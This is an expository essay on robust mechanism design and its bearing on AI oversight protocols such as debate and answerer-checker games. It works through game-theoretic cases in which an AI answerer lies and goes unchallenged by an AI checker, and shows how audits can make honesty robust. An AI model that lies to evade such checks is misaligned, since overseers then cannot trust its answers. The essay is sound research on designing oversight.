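# Robust and rationalizable implementation when overseers do not know what AI systems believe

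## What does an oversight guarantee assume about beliefs?

Robust mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, is the study of which rules for auctions, votes, contracts and similar games still lead to the intended outcome when the designer does not know what the participants believe about one another. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris founded the field in the early 2000s with economic institutions in mind. It is relevant to AI oversight because several proposals for supervising AI systems are also games. One system argues against another, grades it or checks its work, and the humans in charge rely on the incentives to bring out honest answers.

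The best known of these proposals is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems see the same question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge, who may know much less than the debaters, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Each system tries to maximize its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one wins exactly when the other loses. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer and would win if the debate stopped there. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge must be able to weigh these points once a debater raises them, but need not have thought of them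 beforehand.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope that in all Nash equilibria of the game both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Later papers treat the game more formally. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), for instance, models debate as a sequential two-player zero-sum game and defines "debate error" as the distance between the debate's outcome and the true answer.

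A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. But players cannot see each other's strategies, so each responds to what it expects the others to do, and play settles on an equilibrium only if those expectations are right. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, repeat the textbook reading of equilibrium as "rationality plus correct beliefs" and conclude that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce it. They think that a theory of learning may offer a better justification for Nash equilibrium. In debate, each debater needs expectations about what will convince the judge and about what its opponent thinks will convince the judge.

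### Mechanisms, types and hierarchies of belief

A mechanism is a set of rules, chosen by a designer, that determines what each agent may report or do and what outcome and rewards follow. In debate, the statements are the reports, and the verdict determines the rewards. Economists write the designer's goal as a social choice function, which gives the outcome she wants in each state of the world. For a question-answering system, the goal may simply be to accept the answer if and only if it is true.

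Each agent has a payoff type, which is whatever it privately knows that bears on how outcomes are valued, apart from its beliefs about the other agents. An AI system's payoff type would include, for example, how much it stands to gain from getting a false answer accepted. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) broadens an AI agent's type to include the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain. Saying that such a system has preferences need not imply much about its inner life. The paper allows "AI preferences" to be read as shorthand for coherent behaviour, and beliefs can be read the same way.

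An agent's beliefs about other agents come in layers. A debater has a view of how likely its opponent is to bluff, the opponent has a view about that view, and so on without end. Together these layers form the agent's belief hierarchy. They cannot be specified separately, as Dekel and Siniscalchi show with a small coordination game whose lesson also applies to debate. Suppose a debater thinks there is a 50% chance that its opponent will bluff and a 50% chance that its opponent expects to get away with bluffing. An analyst who knows both facts still cannot tell whether the debater considers its opponent rational, because the debater might think the opponent bluffs exactly when it expects to get away with it, or exactly when it expects to be caught. Each layer therefore has to be a joint belief about what the others do and what they think.

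Infinite hierarchies of beliefs are awkward to work with, so in 1967–68 John Harsanyi introduced the type space, a model that lists each agent's possible payoff types together with the beliefs that go with them. Those beliefs are about the other agents' types, which include beliefs of their own, so a short list can generate a hierarchy of any depth. But a short list also excludes many possible beliefs. If the model has just one type for each payoff type, for example, anyone who learns an agent's payoff type also learns everything the agent believes. Bergemann and colleagues instead use the universal type space, which contains every coherent hierarchy. They present it as a benchmark and acknowledge that present AI agents may lack sophisticated beliefs about beliefs.

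Most applied work assumes a common prior, meaning that all agents start from the same probability distribution and update it on private information. Agents with a common prior can disagree only because they have different private information. Bergemann and colleagues drop this assumption and require only that no agent rule out an event the designer considers possible.

In a Bayesian equilibrium, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium on a type space, each type of each agent plays a best reply given its beliefs about which types it faces and a correct expectation of what each of those types will do. The usual guarantee therefore makes two assumptions about beliefs. The type space specifies what agents believe about one another's payoffs and beliefs, and equilibrium specifies what they believe about one another's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game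 Theory* (2015) calls uncertainty about actions "strategic uncertainty" and notes that the study of Bayesian games conventionally leaves it out. It is possible to drop one assumption and keep the other, but the combination can be hard to justify. *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* (Bergemann and Morris, 2017) cites an argument by Dekel and others that the kind of learning that would bring agents to an equilibrium would also bring them to a common prior.

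Partial implementation means that some equilibrium of a mechanism gives the desired outcome. Full implementation is the stronger guarantee that every solution does, where the solutions may be all the equilibria or some wider set. Most work in mechanism design guarantees only partial implementation. Its main tool is the revelation principle, which holds that the designer can achieve any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism by asking agents for their types and making honesty an equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of it for AI agents. The principle does not rule out other, dishonest equilibria of the same rules. Neither does ex post incentive compatibility, under which truth is each agent's best report whatever the others' payoff types, provided that the others report truthfully. Irving and colleagues hope that all Nash equilibria of debate are truthful, which would be full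 implementation with Nash equilibrium as the solution.

### Rationalizability

Suppose the designer assumes only that the agents are rational, that each believes the others are rational, that each believes the others believe this, and so on. The actions she might then see are called rationalizable, a concept Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced in 1984.

A strategy is rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion. The first round considers every strategy of every player and deletes those that are not a best reply to any belief about what the others will do. Each later round does the same, but allows only beliefs about the strategies that remain, and the procedure ends when there is nothing left to delete. A strategy can survive even if the player's belief about the others is incorrect. Dekel and Siniscalchi cite as a well-known result that common belief in rationality has exactly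 the same consequences for play as this kind of iterated deletion.

With private payoff types, the procedure needs only a small change, which Bergemann and Morris set out in their 2017 paper. Each agent knows its own payoff type and regards every combination of the others' payoff types as possible. In each round, an action survives for a given payoff type if it is optimal under some probability distribution over the others' payoff types and actions. The only restriction is that the distribution must give zero weight to any pairing of payoff type and action that an earlier round deleted. Bergemann and Morris call the surviving actions belief-free rationalizable because the test does not depend on the agents' actual probabilities.

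Bergemann and Morris prove that an action is belief-free rationalizable exactly when it can occur in equilibrium once agents may have additional information that the analyst does not know about and need not share a common prior. A designer who assumes equilibrium but does not know the type space therefore faces the same set of actions as one who assumes only belief-free rationalizability.

### An answerer and a checker

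A small game with made-up payoffs illustrates how much an oversight guarantee can depend on its assumptions about beliefs. One AI system, the answerer, chooses between an honest answer and a lie. At the same time another, the checker, chooses whether to challenge the answer. The answerer gets 0 for honesty, gains 0.2 from an unchallenged lie, and loses 0.8 from a challenged one. The checker loses 0.1 whenever it challenges, and gains 0.5 if the challenged answer was a lie. Each cell below lists the answerer's payoff first.

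| | No challenge | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0, 0 | 0, −0.1 |
| **Lie** | 0.2, 0 | −0.8, 0.4 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If the answerer is sure to be honest, the checker lets the answer pass, because a challenge would lower its payoff by 0.1. But if the checker is sure to let the answer pass, the answerer lies. If the answerer is sure to lie, the checker challenges, and if the checker is sure to challenge, the answerer is honest. Both must therefore randomize, and a player randomizes only when it is indifferent between its options. If the checker challenges with probability *q*, a lie is worth 0.2(1 − *q*) − 0.8*q* = 0.2 − *q*, which equals honesty's payoff of zero when *q* is 0.2. If the answerer lies with probability *p*, a challenge is worth 0.5*p* − 0.1, which is zero when *p* is 0.2. In the only equilibrium, the answerer lies 20% of the time and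 the checker challenges 20% of the time, so 16% of all answers are lies that nobody challenges.

Heavier penalties would not reduce lying, because the equilibrium rate of lying depends on the checker's cost and bounty (0.1 divided by 0.5), not on the liar's penalty. If the penalty rises from 0.8 to 8, the answerer still lies 20% of the time. Challenges drop to about 2.4%, because fewer are needed to deter lying, and unchallenged lies rise to about 19.5% of answers.

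Without the equilibrium assumption, even the 20% figure no longer holds. Lying is a best reply to the belief that no challenge is coming, not challenging to the belief that the answer is honest, honesty to the belief that a challenge is coming, and challenging to the belief that the answer is a lie. Each of the four actions is a best reply to another, so none can be deleted and all four are rationalizable. The heavier penalty makes no difference here either, because an answerer that is sure it won't be challenged expects to avoid a penalty of any size.

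In the worst case, the answerer lies every time because it thinks the checker trusts it. The checker does trust it, because it believes that fear of a challenge keeps the answerer honest. Both are rational and believe the other is rational, but the checker is wrong about what the answerer expects.

Requiring equilibrium does not help either if the type space is left open. Suppose the answerer has two types, a liar certain that it faces a lax checker and an honest type certain that it faces a strict one. The checker also has two types, a lax one certain that the answerer is honest and a strict one certain that it is the liar. With the payoffs unchanged, each type plays a best reply and correctly predicts the action of the type it expects to face, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium. Yet if the liar meets the lax checker, the answerer is certain to lie and go unchallenged. No common prior could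 produce these four beliefs, because together they would force every type's probability to zero, but a designer who cannot justify assuming a common prior cannot exclude them on that ground.

The designer can change the payoffs so that honesty no longer depends on what the answerer expects the checker to do. Suppose an independent audit catches 25% of lies, and a lie caught by the audit gives the answerer −0.8, the same as a challenged lie. An unchallenged lie is now worth 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.05, and a challenged lie is still worth −0.8. Honesty is worth 0, so it beats lying under every belief about the checker, and the first round of deletion removes lying. The checker must then expect honesty, so challenging would lower its payoff by 0.1. The second round therefore removes challenging, leaving only honesty and no challenge. For this result, the designer needs to assume only that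 the answerer is rational and knows the audit rate, and that the checker is rational and believes the answerer is rational.

The audit has to catch more than 20% of lies, because 20% was the rate of challenges in the old equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the answerer had to believe it had a one-in-five chance of being exposed. With the audit, it actually faces that risk, whatever the checker does.

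But the auditors must be able to recognize a lie, and debate exists because human overseers often cannot. If they examine a quarter of the answers and recognize only three in four of the lies among them, the catch rate falls to 18.75%, an unchallenged lie again yields slightly more than honesty, and all four actions return. An average catch rate of 20% may also be too low, because an answerer that can identify the lies auditors tend to miss will tell those. The 20% must therefore hold for the lie that is hardest to catch. If auditors also wrongly punish honest answers, with the same penalty of 0.8, honesty remains the better choice only if they do so in fewer than 6.25% of cases.

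The audit has to catch even more lies when payoff types are private. Suppose that the answerer gains either 0.2 or 0.4 from an unchallenged lie, and that only the answerer knows which. With the 25% audit, the low-gain type still never lies. For the high-gain type, an unchallenged lie is worth 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, so lying survives. The checker may then believe that it faces a high-gain liar, so challenging and the rest of the circle survive too. The designer may think high-gain answerers are rare, but the deletion procedure ignores her estimate because it lets the checker believe anything about which type it faces. To remove the lie for both types, the audit has to catch more than 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third, of lies. In general, a guarantee of this kind has to hold for whichever type gains most from lying among those the designer is unwilling to rule out.

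### Wilson's demand and the Institute's agenda

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson made the general objection that game theory assumes too much common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Wilson wrote that game theory is good for working out the consequences of trading rules that really are common knowledge, but deficient where it treats things like one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences as common knowledge. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions," he wrote, "will the theory approximate reality." *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) quotes the passage at length. Economists call this view the Wilson doctrine.

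A designer can follow the doctrine and still have no guarantee if the doctrine is taken as a demand for simple rules. Wilson asked in 1985 for trading rules that do not rely on the agents' probability assessments, and other economists have asked for "detail-free" rules. Without the audit, the answerer and checker game passes that test, because its rules mention answers, challenges and payments but no probabilities. Its outcome still depends entirely on what the two systems believe.

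Bergemann and Morris's approach to the doctrine addresses this by making hidden assumptions explicit as features of a type space and then enlarging that space. They build on Harsanyi's observation that less common knowledge means a larger type space. In the abstract of *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), they write that the literature "assumes too much common knowledge". Enlarging the type space can overturn standard results. In the usual model of an auction where bidders know their own valuations, first-price and second-price auctions raise the same revenue on average. Hanming Fang and Morris let each bidder also receive a noisy signal of the rival's valuation, and found that this equivalence failed and that neither format raised more in general.

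The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds research, has recently brought this demand to AI oversight. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a list of research it would like to see, AISI expresses interest in "how robust proposals are to different equilibrium concepts or modelling assumptions". It wants to know under what assumptions debate protocols fail, whether other accounts of bounded rationality would change the equilibria of debate, and what the correct solution concepts are for interactions between AI systems. A separate heading covers robust mechanism design and cites the 2005 paper, but the questions under it are mostly about actions that a designer did not foresee and hardly at all about beliefs. The Alignment Project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a forum version of the same text, invites applications to an international fund of over £15 million.

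In September 2026, Bergemann, Koh and Morris published a framework in which AI agents have unknown preferences and capabilities, full belief hierarchies and no common prior. Its general theorems concern what at least one equilibrium can achieve. In a footnote, they describe robust full implementation, which would cover every equilibrium on every type space, as "important and left for future work".

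## When is truth-telling an equilibrium whatever the agents believe?

In their 2005 paper, Bergemann and Morris ask when a designer can partially implement a goal on every type space, possibly using a different mechanism for each. For a broad class of goals, she can do this exactly when the goal is ex post implementable, meaning that some ex post incentive compatible mechanism achieves it. This condition doesn't depend on the agents' beliefs, so the designer can check it without knowing them.

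### The equivalence and its proof

Write *θᵢ* for agent *i*'s payoff type, *θ₋ᵢ* for the payoff types of everyone else, *f* for the social choice function, and *uᵢ*(*x*, *θ*) for agent *i*'s payoff from outcome *x* when the true payoff types are *θ* = (*θᵢ*, *θ₋ᵢ*). The function *f* is ex post incentive compatible if, for every agent, every combination of true payoff types and every false report *θ′ᵢ*,

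*uᵢ*( *f*(*θᵢ*, *θ₋ᵢ*), *θ* ) ≥ *uᵢ*( *f*(*θ′ᵢ*, *θ₋ᵢ*), *θ* ).

The others' payoff types appear twice on each side, inside *f* as their reports and inside *θ* as their true types. Using the same *θ₋ᵢ* in both places assumes that the others report honestly. If they do, an agent that later learned everyone's payoff type would not regret having reported honestly itself.

This condition is sufficient. Suppose the designer asks each agent for its payoff type and applies *f* to the answers. An agent that expects the others to be honest compares the averages of the two sides of the inequality, weighted by its beliefs about *θ₋ᵢ*. Since the inequality holds for every *θ₋ᵢ*, it also holds on average under any beliefs. Honesty is therefore a Bayesian equilibrium on every type space, and the designer can use the same mechanism for all of them.

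To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the designer can achieve *f* on every type space. Then she can achieve it on one where agent *i*, whatever its payoff type, is certain that the others have some particular payoff types *θ₋ᵢ*. In the equilibrium that achieves *f* there, agent *i* with payoff type *θᵢ* expects the outcome *f*(*θᵢ*, *θ₋ᵢ*). If it instead acted as it would with payoff type *θ′ᵢ*, it would expect *f*(*θ′ᵢ*, *θ₋ᵢ*). In equilibrium it does not gain by doing this, which is the ex post inequality at that *θ₋ᵢ*. The same argument applies to every agent and every *θ₋ᵢ*, so the whole condition holds.

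The argument does not depend on this kind of certainty, which looks extreme. In a supplement to the paper, Bergemann and Morris give conditions under which the equivalence holds even if the designer considers only type spaces with a common prior, one belief for each payoff type, and positive probability on every combination of payoff types. So under those conditions, a common prior does not make her task easier if she does not know which prior it is.

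The proof relied on the designer wanting exactly one outcome in each state. Bergemann and Morris prove the equivalence for a wider class of environments, which they call separable. This class also includes quasilinear environments with no restrictions on transfers. In the quasilinear environments, an agent's payoff is its value for the decision plus the money it receives, and the designer cares about the decision but not the transfers. She may use different payments on different type spaces, but she can still combine them into an ex post incentive compatible mechanism. When the others report *θ₋ᵢ*, she gives agent *i* the payments that worked on the type space where *i* was certain of *θ₋ᵢ*.

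This construction can fail if the payments must sum to zero, because agent 1's payment comes from one type space and agent 2's from another, and the two need not cancel. Bergemann and Morris show that the equivalence fails in some environments with a balanced budget.

It can also fail when the designer would accept more than one outcome, because a mechanism can then make the choice among them depend on an agent's beliefs. Suppose a planning system knows whether a job should go ahead, and a second system knows which of two tools suits the job. If the job should go ahead, the designer is content with either tool. Otherwise, she wants the job dropped. When the job should go ahead, the planner gets 1 from the suitable tool, −1 from the unsuitable one and −0.5 from dropping the job. When it should not, the planner prefers to drop it. The second system always prefers the unsuitable tool, perhaps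 because it earns more from longer jobs.

The designer can simply let the planner decide. It will pick the tool it thinks more likely to be suitable, from which it expects at least 0, so it drops the job only when it should. This works on every type space, yet no ex post incentive compatible rule achieves the goal. If the rule always uses the same tool, a planner that learned the tool was unsuitable would wish it had asked for the job to be dropped. If the rule uses whichever tool the second system calls suitable, the second system lies. And if the rule uses whichever tool the second system calls unsuitable, the second system is honest, but the planner always gets −1 and would rather drop the job. (The example assumes that the designer cannot toss a coin. A fair toss between the tools would give the planner 0 on average in either case, and honesty would again be free of regret.)

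### Private values

Values are private when an agent's payoff depends only on the outcome and its own payoff type. In the inequality above, *θ₋ᵢ* then matters only as what the others report. A condition that holds for every truthful *θ₋ᵢ* therefore holds for every report the others could make, true or false, so honesty is a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. Bergemann and Morris point out that ex post implementation is therefore the same as dominant-strategy implementation when values are private. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for designers who do not assume a common prior: robust partial implementation reduces to strategy-proofness, another name for dominant-strategy honesty.

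This is a much stronger guarantee than equilibrium usually provides. The 25% audit gave the same kind of guarantee in the game between the answerer and the checker. With private values, the designer gets this guarantee for any single-valued goal that can be achieved on every type space.

### An auction with interdependent values

The guarantee is weaker when one agent's private information affects another agent's payoff. Suppose two bidders compete for an object, and each has a private signal between 0 and 1 about its worth. Each bidder values the object at its own signal plus half the other's. The higher report wins, and the winner pays 1.5 times the other bidder's report.

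If both bidders are honest, the winner gets an object worth its own signal plus half the other's and pays 1.5 times the other's signal, so it gains the difference between the two signals. That difference is positive exactly when the winner has the higher signal, so neither bidder can gain by changing who wins. With signals of 0.8 and 0.5, the first bidder gets an object worth 1.05 to it, pays 0.75 and gains 0.3. The second values the object at 0.9 but would have to outbid 0.8 and pay 1.2 to win it. Honesty is therefore an ex post equilibrium, whatever each bidder believes about the other's signal.

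Now suppose the second bidder still has a signal of 0.5 but reports 0.75. If the first bidder reports its true signal of 0.8, it wins and pays 1.125 for an object that is still worth only 1.05 to it. It loses 0.075, so it would have done better to report less than 0.75 and let the second bidder win. The exaggeration costs the second bidder nothing, because when the first bidder reports 0.8, the second loses the auction whether it reports 0.5 or 0.75.

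Merely expecting another bidder to exaggerate can change the outcome. Suppose the first bidder expects the second to inflate every signal by half. The first bidder then interprets a report of *r* as a signal of *r*/1.5, so it values the object at its own signal plus *r*/3 and would pay 1.5*r* if it won. Winning is profitable only if *r* is below six sevenths of its own signal, so with a signal of 0.8 it reports about 0.69. If the second bidder reports 0.75, it wins even though the first bidder values the object more.

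Changing the pricing rule would not generally solve the problem. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains that we cannot expect truth-telling to be a dominant strategy in such settings, because one agent's misreport can lead the auctioneer to overcharge another.

In an ex post equilibrium, the designer thus need not know what the bidders believe about each other's types, but each bidder must still expect the other to behave honestly. The same may be true of two AI systems that each have part of the evidence on a question. An overseer with an ex post incentive compatible protocol need not know what each system thinks the other has found, but she does need each to expect the other to report it accurately. Whether she can do without that expectation is a question about full implementation on all type spaces.

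### Signals with more than one dimension

Each bidder in the auction had one number to report. Suppose instead that bidder A has two pieces of private information about an object, an estimate of its resale value and a personal taste for it. A values the object at the sum of the two. Bidder B values it at its resale value plus 0.4, whatever A's taste. If A's estimate is 0.6 and its taste is 0.2, the object is worth 0.8 to A and 1.0 to B. If the estimate is 0.2 and the taste is 0.6, the object is still worth 0.8 to A but 0.6 to B. A designer who wants the object to go to whoever values it most should give it to B in the first case and to A in the second. But A values the object equally in both cases, so no price will make A buy it in the second case and not in the first.

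Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) prove a far more general result in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*. They assume that signals are multidimensional, that each agent's valuation can depend on the others' signals, and that agents can make and receive payments. They also assume that the valuation functions are generic, which rules out special cases that would disappear if the functions changed slightly. Under these conditions, the only deterministic social choice functions that are ex post implementable are constant, so the designer has to choose the same outcome whatever the agents know.

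The proof depends on how one piece of information can substitute for another. For A, an extra 0.1 of taste makes up for 0.1 less of resale value, but for B no amount of A's taste does. Jehiel and colleagues show that if a rule responds to signals at all, ex post incentive compatibility requires certain rates of substitution like these to be the same for all agents. This requirement amounts to a system of differential equations that generic valuation functions do not satisfy.

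The word "generic" matters here because in many markets each buyer cares only about what it gets itself and is exactly indifferent to what others get. Such indifference is not generic, but it is common in economic models. Bikhchandani's 2006 reply, first circulated as *The Limits of Ex Post Implementation Revisited*, shows that ex post implementation is possible for private goods of this kind, even with multidimensional signals. Suppose A's value depends partly on B's signal, and the designer asks both for their signals and sells to A at a fixed price whenever the reports imply that A's value exceeds it. A has no reason to lie if B is honest, and B has no reason to lie because it never gets the object and does not care whether A does. If B cared even slightly, it would distort its report to influence the sale.

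Another way to avoid the general impossibility is to weaken the requirement. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) requires only that each agent's strategy be optimal given the information the mechanism discloses, and shows by example that the impossibility need not carry over. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) notes that this requirement coincides with the ex post one when a mechanism asks agents for their types and discloses every report, so avoiding the impossibility this way depends on keeping something hidden. If some reports stay hidden, an agent's best choice may again depend on what it believes about them.

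The same paper on data-driven design shows that implementation can also fail when each agent's signal is a single number. It constructs a case in which no mechanism that relies on messages alone can implement the efficient allocation in posterior equilibrium. For the sale of a single object, *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* (2021) shows that an allocation rule is ex post implementable if and only if it satisfies "eventual monotonicity", a weaker version of the usual requirement that a bidder's chance of winning must not fall as its signal rises.

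AI oversight fits the impossibility result better than it fits Bikhchandani's reply. What a system knows about a difficult answer rarely comes down to one number, and a decision to accept or reject the answer is not a private good, since every system with a stake in the verdict cares about it. However, Jehiel and colleagues treat valuations as given, and a developer has some influence over what AI systems value. If two systems had exactly the same valuations, the designer could always choose the outcome they both like best, and neither would gain by misleading her about its signals while the other was honest. The theorem would not apply, because identical valuations are not generic. But small differences between the systems' valuations would make the theorem apply again, and the outcome they both like best may not be the one the designer wants.

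### Would it help to ask about beliefs?

So far the designer has wanted a particular outcome for each combination of payoff types. A seller who wants as much revenue as possible has no such fixed outcome in mind, and her best auction usually depends on the bidders' beliefs as well as their valuations. If she does not know their beliefs, she could ask. In an early version of *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Ely and Chung (2004) point out that Wilson's doctrine seems to recommend this. The fewer assumptions a designer makes, the more questions she should ask, until she is asking for entire belief hierarchies. Yet economists who follow the doctrine tend to use very simple mechanisms.

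*Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms* (Chung and Ely, 2007) gives a reason to use simple auctions when bidders have private values. The seller trusts her estimate of how the bidders' valuations are distributed, perhaps because she has data from past auctions, but knows nothing about their beliefs. An auction with dominant strategies earns her the same expected revenue whatever the bidders believe, while a more complicated auction may earn more under some beliefs and less under others. According to the summary in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026), the best dominant-strategy auction has the highest worst-case expected revenue of all mechanisms if the distribution of valuations is regular.

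A bidder's "virtual valuation" is its valuation minus an allowance for what the seller must concede to bidders with higher valuations so that they don't pretend to have this one. The distribution of valuations is regular if a bidder whose virtual valuation is at least zero and at least as high as everyone else's would have strictly the highest virtual valuation if its own valuation were higher. Ely and Chung show that two standard assumptions, a monotone hazard rate and a strong form of positive correlation between valuations, are together sufficient for regularity.

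They illustrate the result with two bidders, whose valuations have the following probabilities.

| | Bidder 1 values it at 4 | Bidder 1 values it at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 2 values it at 11** | 30% | 10% |
| **Bidder 2 values it at 5** | 30% | 30% |

In the best dominant-strategy auction, the seller sells the object to bidder 2 for 11 if bidder 2's valuation is high, and to bidder 1 for 9 if only bidder 1's is high. If both valuations are low, she keeps the object. Her expected revenue is 0.4 × 11 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.1.

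To show that the seller cannot guarantee more, Ely and Chung construct beliefs under which no other auction does better. When bidder 1's own valuation is low, it thinks there is a 40% chance that bidder 2's is high. When its own is high, it thinks the chance is 25%. The seller puts the first chance at 50%, but she cannot profit from this disagreement by offering a bet, because a high-valuation bidder 1 would take the bet too. Suppose she pays bidder 1 an amount of 1 if bidder 2's valuation turns out low, and receives 1.2 if it turns out high. A low-valuation bidder 1 expects to gain 0.12 and accepts, and the seller expects to gain 0.1 from it. But a high-valuation bidder 1 expects to gain 0.45 from the same bet. The auction leaves it no surplus, since it pays its full valuation of 9 when it wins, so it pretends to have a low valuation to get the bet. Averaged over both of bidder 1's possible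 valuations, the seller loses 0.12.

Under these beliefs, the seller also loses money if she sells to bidder 1 even when its valuation is low and attaches a bet to deter the high-valuation bidder 1. Ely and Chung's general recipe gives each bidder the beliefs about its rivals that the seller would hold if she knew only that the bidder's valuation was at least its actual value. The seller then cannot profit from differences in belief.

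The justification has limits. In an irregular example from Ely and Chung, bidder 1 values the object at 5 or 10, bidder 2 values it at 2 or 4, and the two valuations are negatively correlated. Whatever the seller thinks about the bidders' beliefs, some other auction gives her a higher expected revenue than the best dominant-strategy auction. Their 2004 paper leaves open whether a seller who cares only about the worst case, rather than expected revenue, might still choose a dominant-strategy auction.

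The result can also depend on dropping the common prior. In the example with valuations of 4 or 9 and 5 or 11, whenever the agents' beliefs come from a common prior, some auction earns more than 7.1. Ely and Chung do not think this counts against their theorem, because it would be odd to follow Wilson in weakening common knowledge assumptions while insisting on a common prior. But a designer who knows something about the agents' beliefs may be able to use that knowledge.

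Later work extends the result beyond single-object auctions. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence* lists Chen and Li (2018), on general social choice environments, and Yamashita and Zhu (2022), on ex post mechanisms with interdependent values. *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019), a comment on Chung and Ely that concerns side bets, criticizes the result. Side bets can improve on the best dominant-strategy auction. With three bidders, a seller could run that auction and also let the first two bet with each other on the third's valuation, for a small fee. The bet gives nobody a reason to misreport a valuation. The seller collects the fee if the two bidders disagree about the third, and otherwise they don't bet and revenue is unchanged. She therefore never earns less than she would without the bet and sometimes earns more, although her worst case is no better, as Chung and Ely's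 theorem requires.

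## When does every reasonable report lead to the right outcome?

In the auction with interdependent values, honesty was an ex post equilibrium, but one bidder's suspicion of the other was enough to send the object to the wrong bidder. To rule this out, a designer needs robust implementation, which means that every equilibrium on every type space gives the outcome she wants. Bergemann and Morris (2009) show in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* that, in a large class of problems, this requires strict ex post incentive compatibility and payoffs that do not depend too heavily on other agents' private information.

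### One procedure for all type spaces

Belief-free deletion leaves exactly the messages that some type sends in some equilibrium on some type space, so the designer doesn't have to check each type space separately.

No equilibrium message is ever deleted. Take any equilibrium on any type space. At the start, every message is available. Suppose that all the messages sent in this equilibrium have survived some number of rounds. A type that sends message *m* finds *m* optimal given its beliefs, and in equilibrium those beliefs give weight only to pairs of payoff type and message that actually occur together. All these pairs have survived, so the type's belief is allowed in the next round, and *m* survives that round as well.

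For the converse, suppose the deletion has stopped. Each surviving pair of payoff type and message then has a belief about the others' surviving pairs that makes the message optimal. We can build a type space in which an agent has one type for every surviving pair, and each type holds that belief and sends the message in its pair. Every type then plays a best reply and correctly predicts what each other type would do, so this is an equilibrium, and every surviving message occurs in it. The construction does not require the beliefs of different types to be consistent with one another, so the type space will not usually have a common prior. Bergemann and Morris trace the logic to a 1987 result of Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel for games without private information.

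The designer now asks whether every surviving combination of messages gives the right outcome. With private values, strict ex post incentive compatibility makes honesty strictly dominant, so the first round of elimination removes every lie. Any further difficulty must come from interdependent values.

### A public good

Bergemann and Morris illustrate this with a public good whose cost is half the square of the amount supplied. There are *I* agents, each with a private signal *θᵢ* between 0 and 1. Agent *i* values each unit of the good at

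*θᵢ* + *γ* Σⱼ *θⱼ*,

where the sum runs over the other agents and *γ* measures how much their signals matter to it. Adding up everyone's value per unit gives (1 + *γ*(*I* − 1)) times the sum of all the signals. The best amount to supply equals this total, because that is where the cost of one more unit catches up with its value.

The designer asks for the signals and supplies the amount that would be best if the reports *rᵢ* were true. She charges agent *i*

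(1 + *γ*(*I* − 1)) × (*γrᵢ* Σⱼ *rⱼ* + *rᵢ*²/2).

Agent *i*'s payoff is then 1 + *γ*(*I* − 1) times

(*θᵢ* + *γ* Σⱼ *θⱼ*)(*rᵢ* + Σⱼ *rⱼ*) − *γrᵢ* Σⱼ *rⱼ* − *rᵢ*²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to *rᵢ* to zero gives the best report:

*rᵢ* = *θᵢ* + *γ* Σⱼ (*θⱼ* − *rⱼ*).

An agent's best report is its own signal plus *γ* times the total amount by which the others understate theirs. If the others are honest, its only best report is therefore its true signal, however large *γ* is. Suppose instead that *γ* = 0.25, two agents have signals of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second reports 0.2. The first should then report 0.65, because 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.2 equals its true value per unit, 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70.

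In the first round of deletion, an agent may believe anything about the others. At worst, it believes that they all have a signal of 1 and report 0, or the reverse, so its best report is at most *γ*(*I* − 1) away from its signal. In the second round, it knows that the others' reports are all within that distance of their signals, so its own best report is off by at most *γ*(*I* − 1) times as much, or (*γ*(*I* − 1))². If *γ*(*I* − 1) is at most 1, the largest surviving misreport after *k* rounds is (*γ*(*I* − 1))*ᵏ*. Otherwise, deletion doesn't limit misreports. The table applies the formula to three cases.

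| Agents | *γ* | *γ*(*I* − 1) | Largest misreport after 3 rounds | Rounds until it is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | no limit | never |

In the same cases, we can work backwards from a misreport to the expectations that would justify it. With two agents and *γ* = 0.25, an agent that misreports by 0.01 must expect the other to misreport by 0.04 in the opposite direction. The other would have to expect a misreport of 0.16, which would require one of 0.64, and then one of 2.56. Signals and reports lie between 0 and 1, so the chain breaks at the fourth step. In the second case, the required misreport grows by only a quarter at each step, so the chain breaks at the 21st step. In the third, a smaller misreport is enough to justify each one, so the chain never breaks.

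Each round relies on one more layer of belief in the others' rationality. The first two cases both pass the test, but the second is much less safe if the agents reason only a few steps ahead, because after three rounds an agent in it can still be off by half the range of possible signals.

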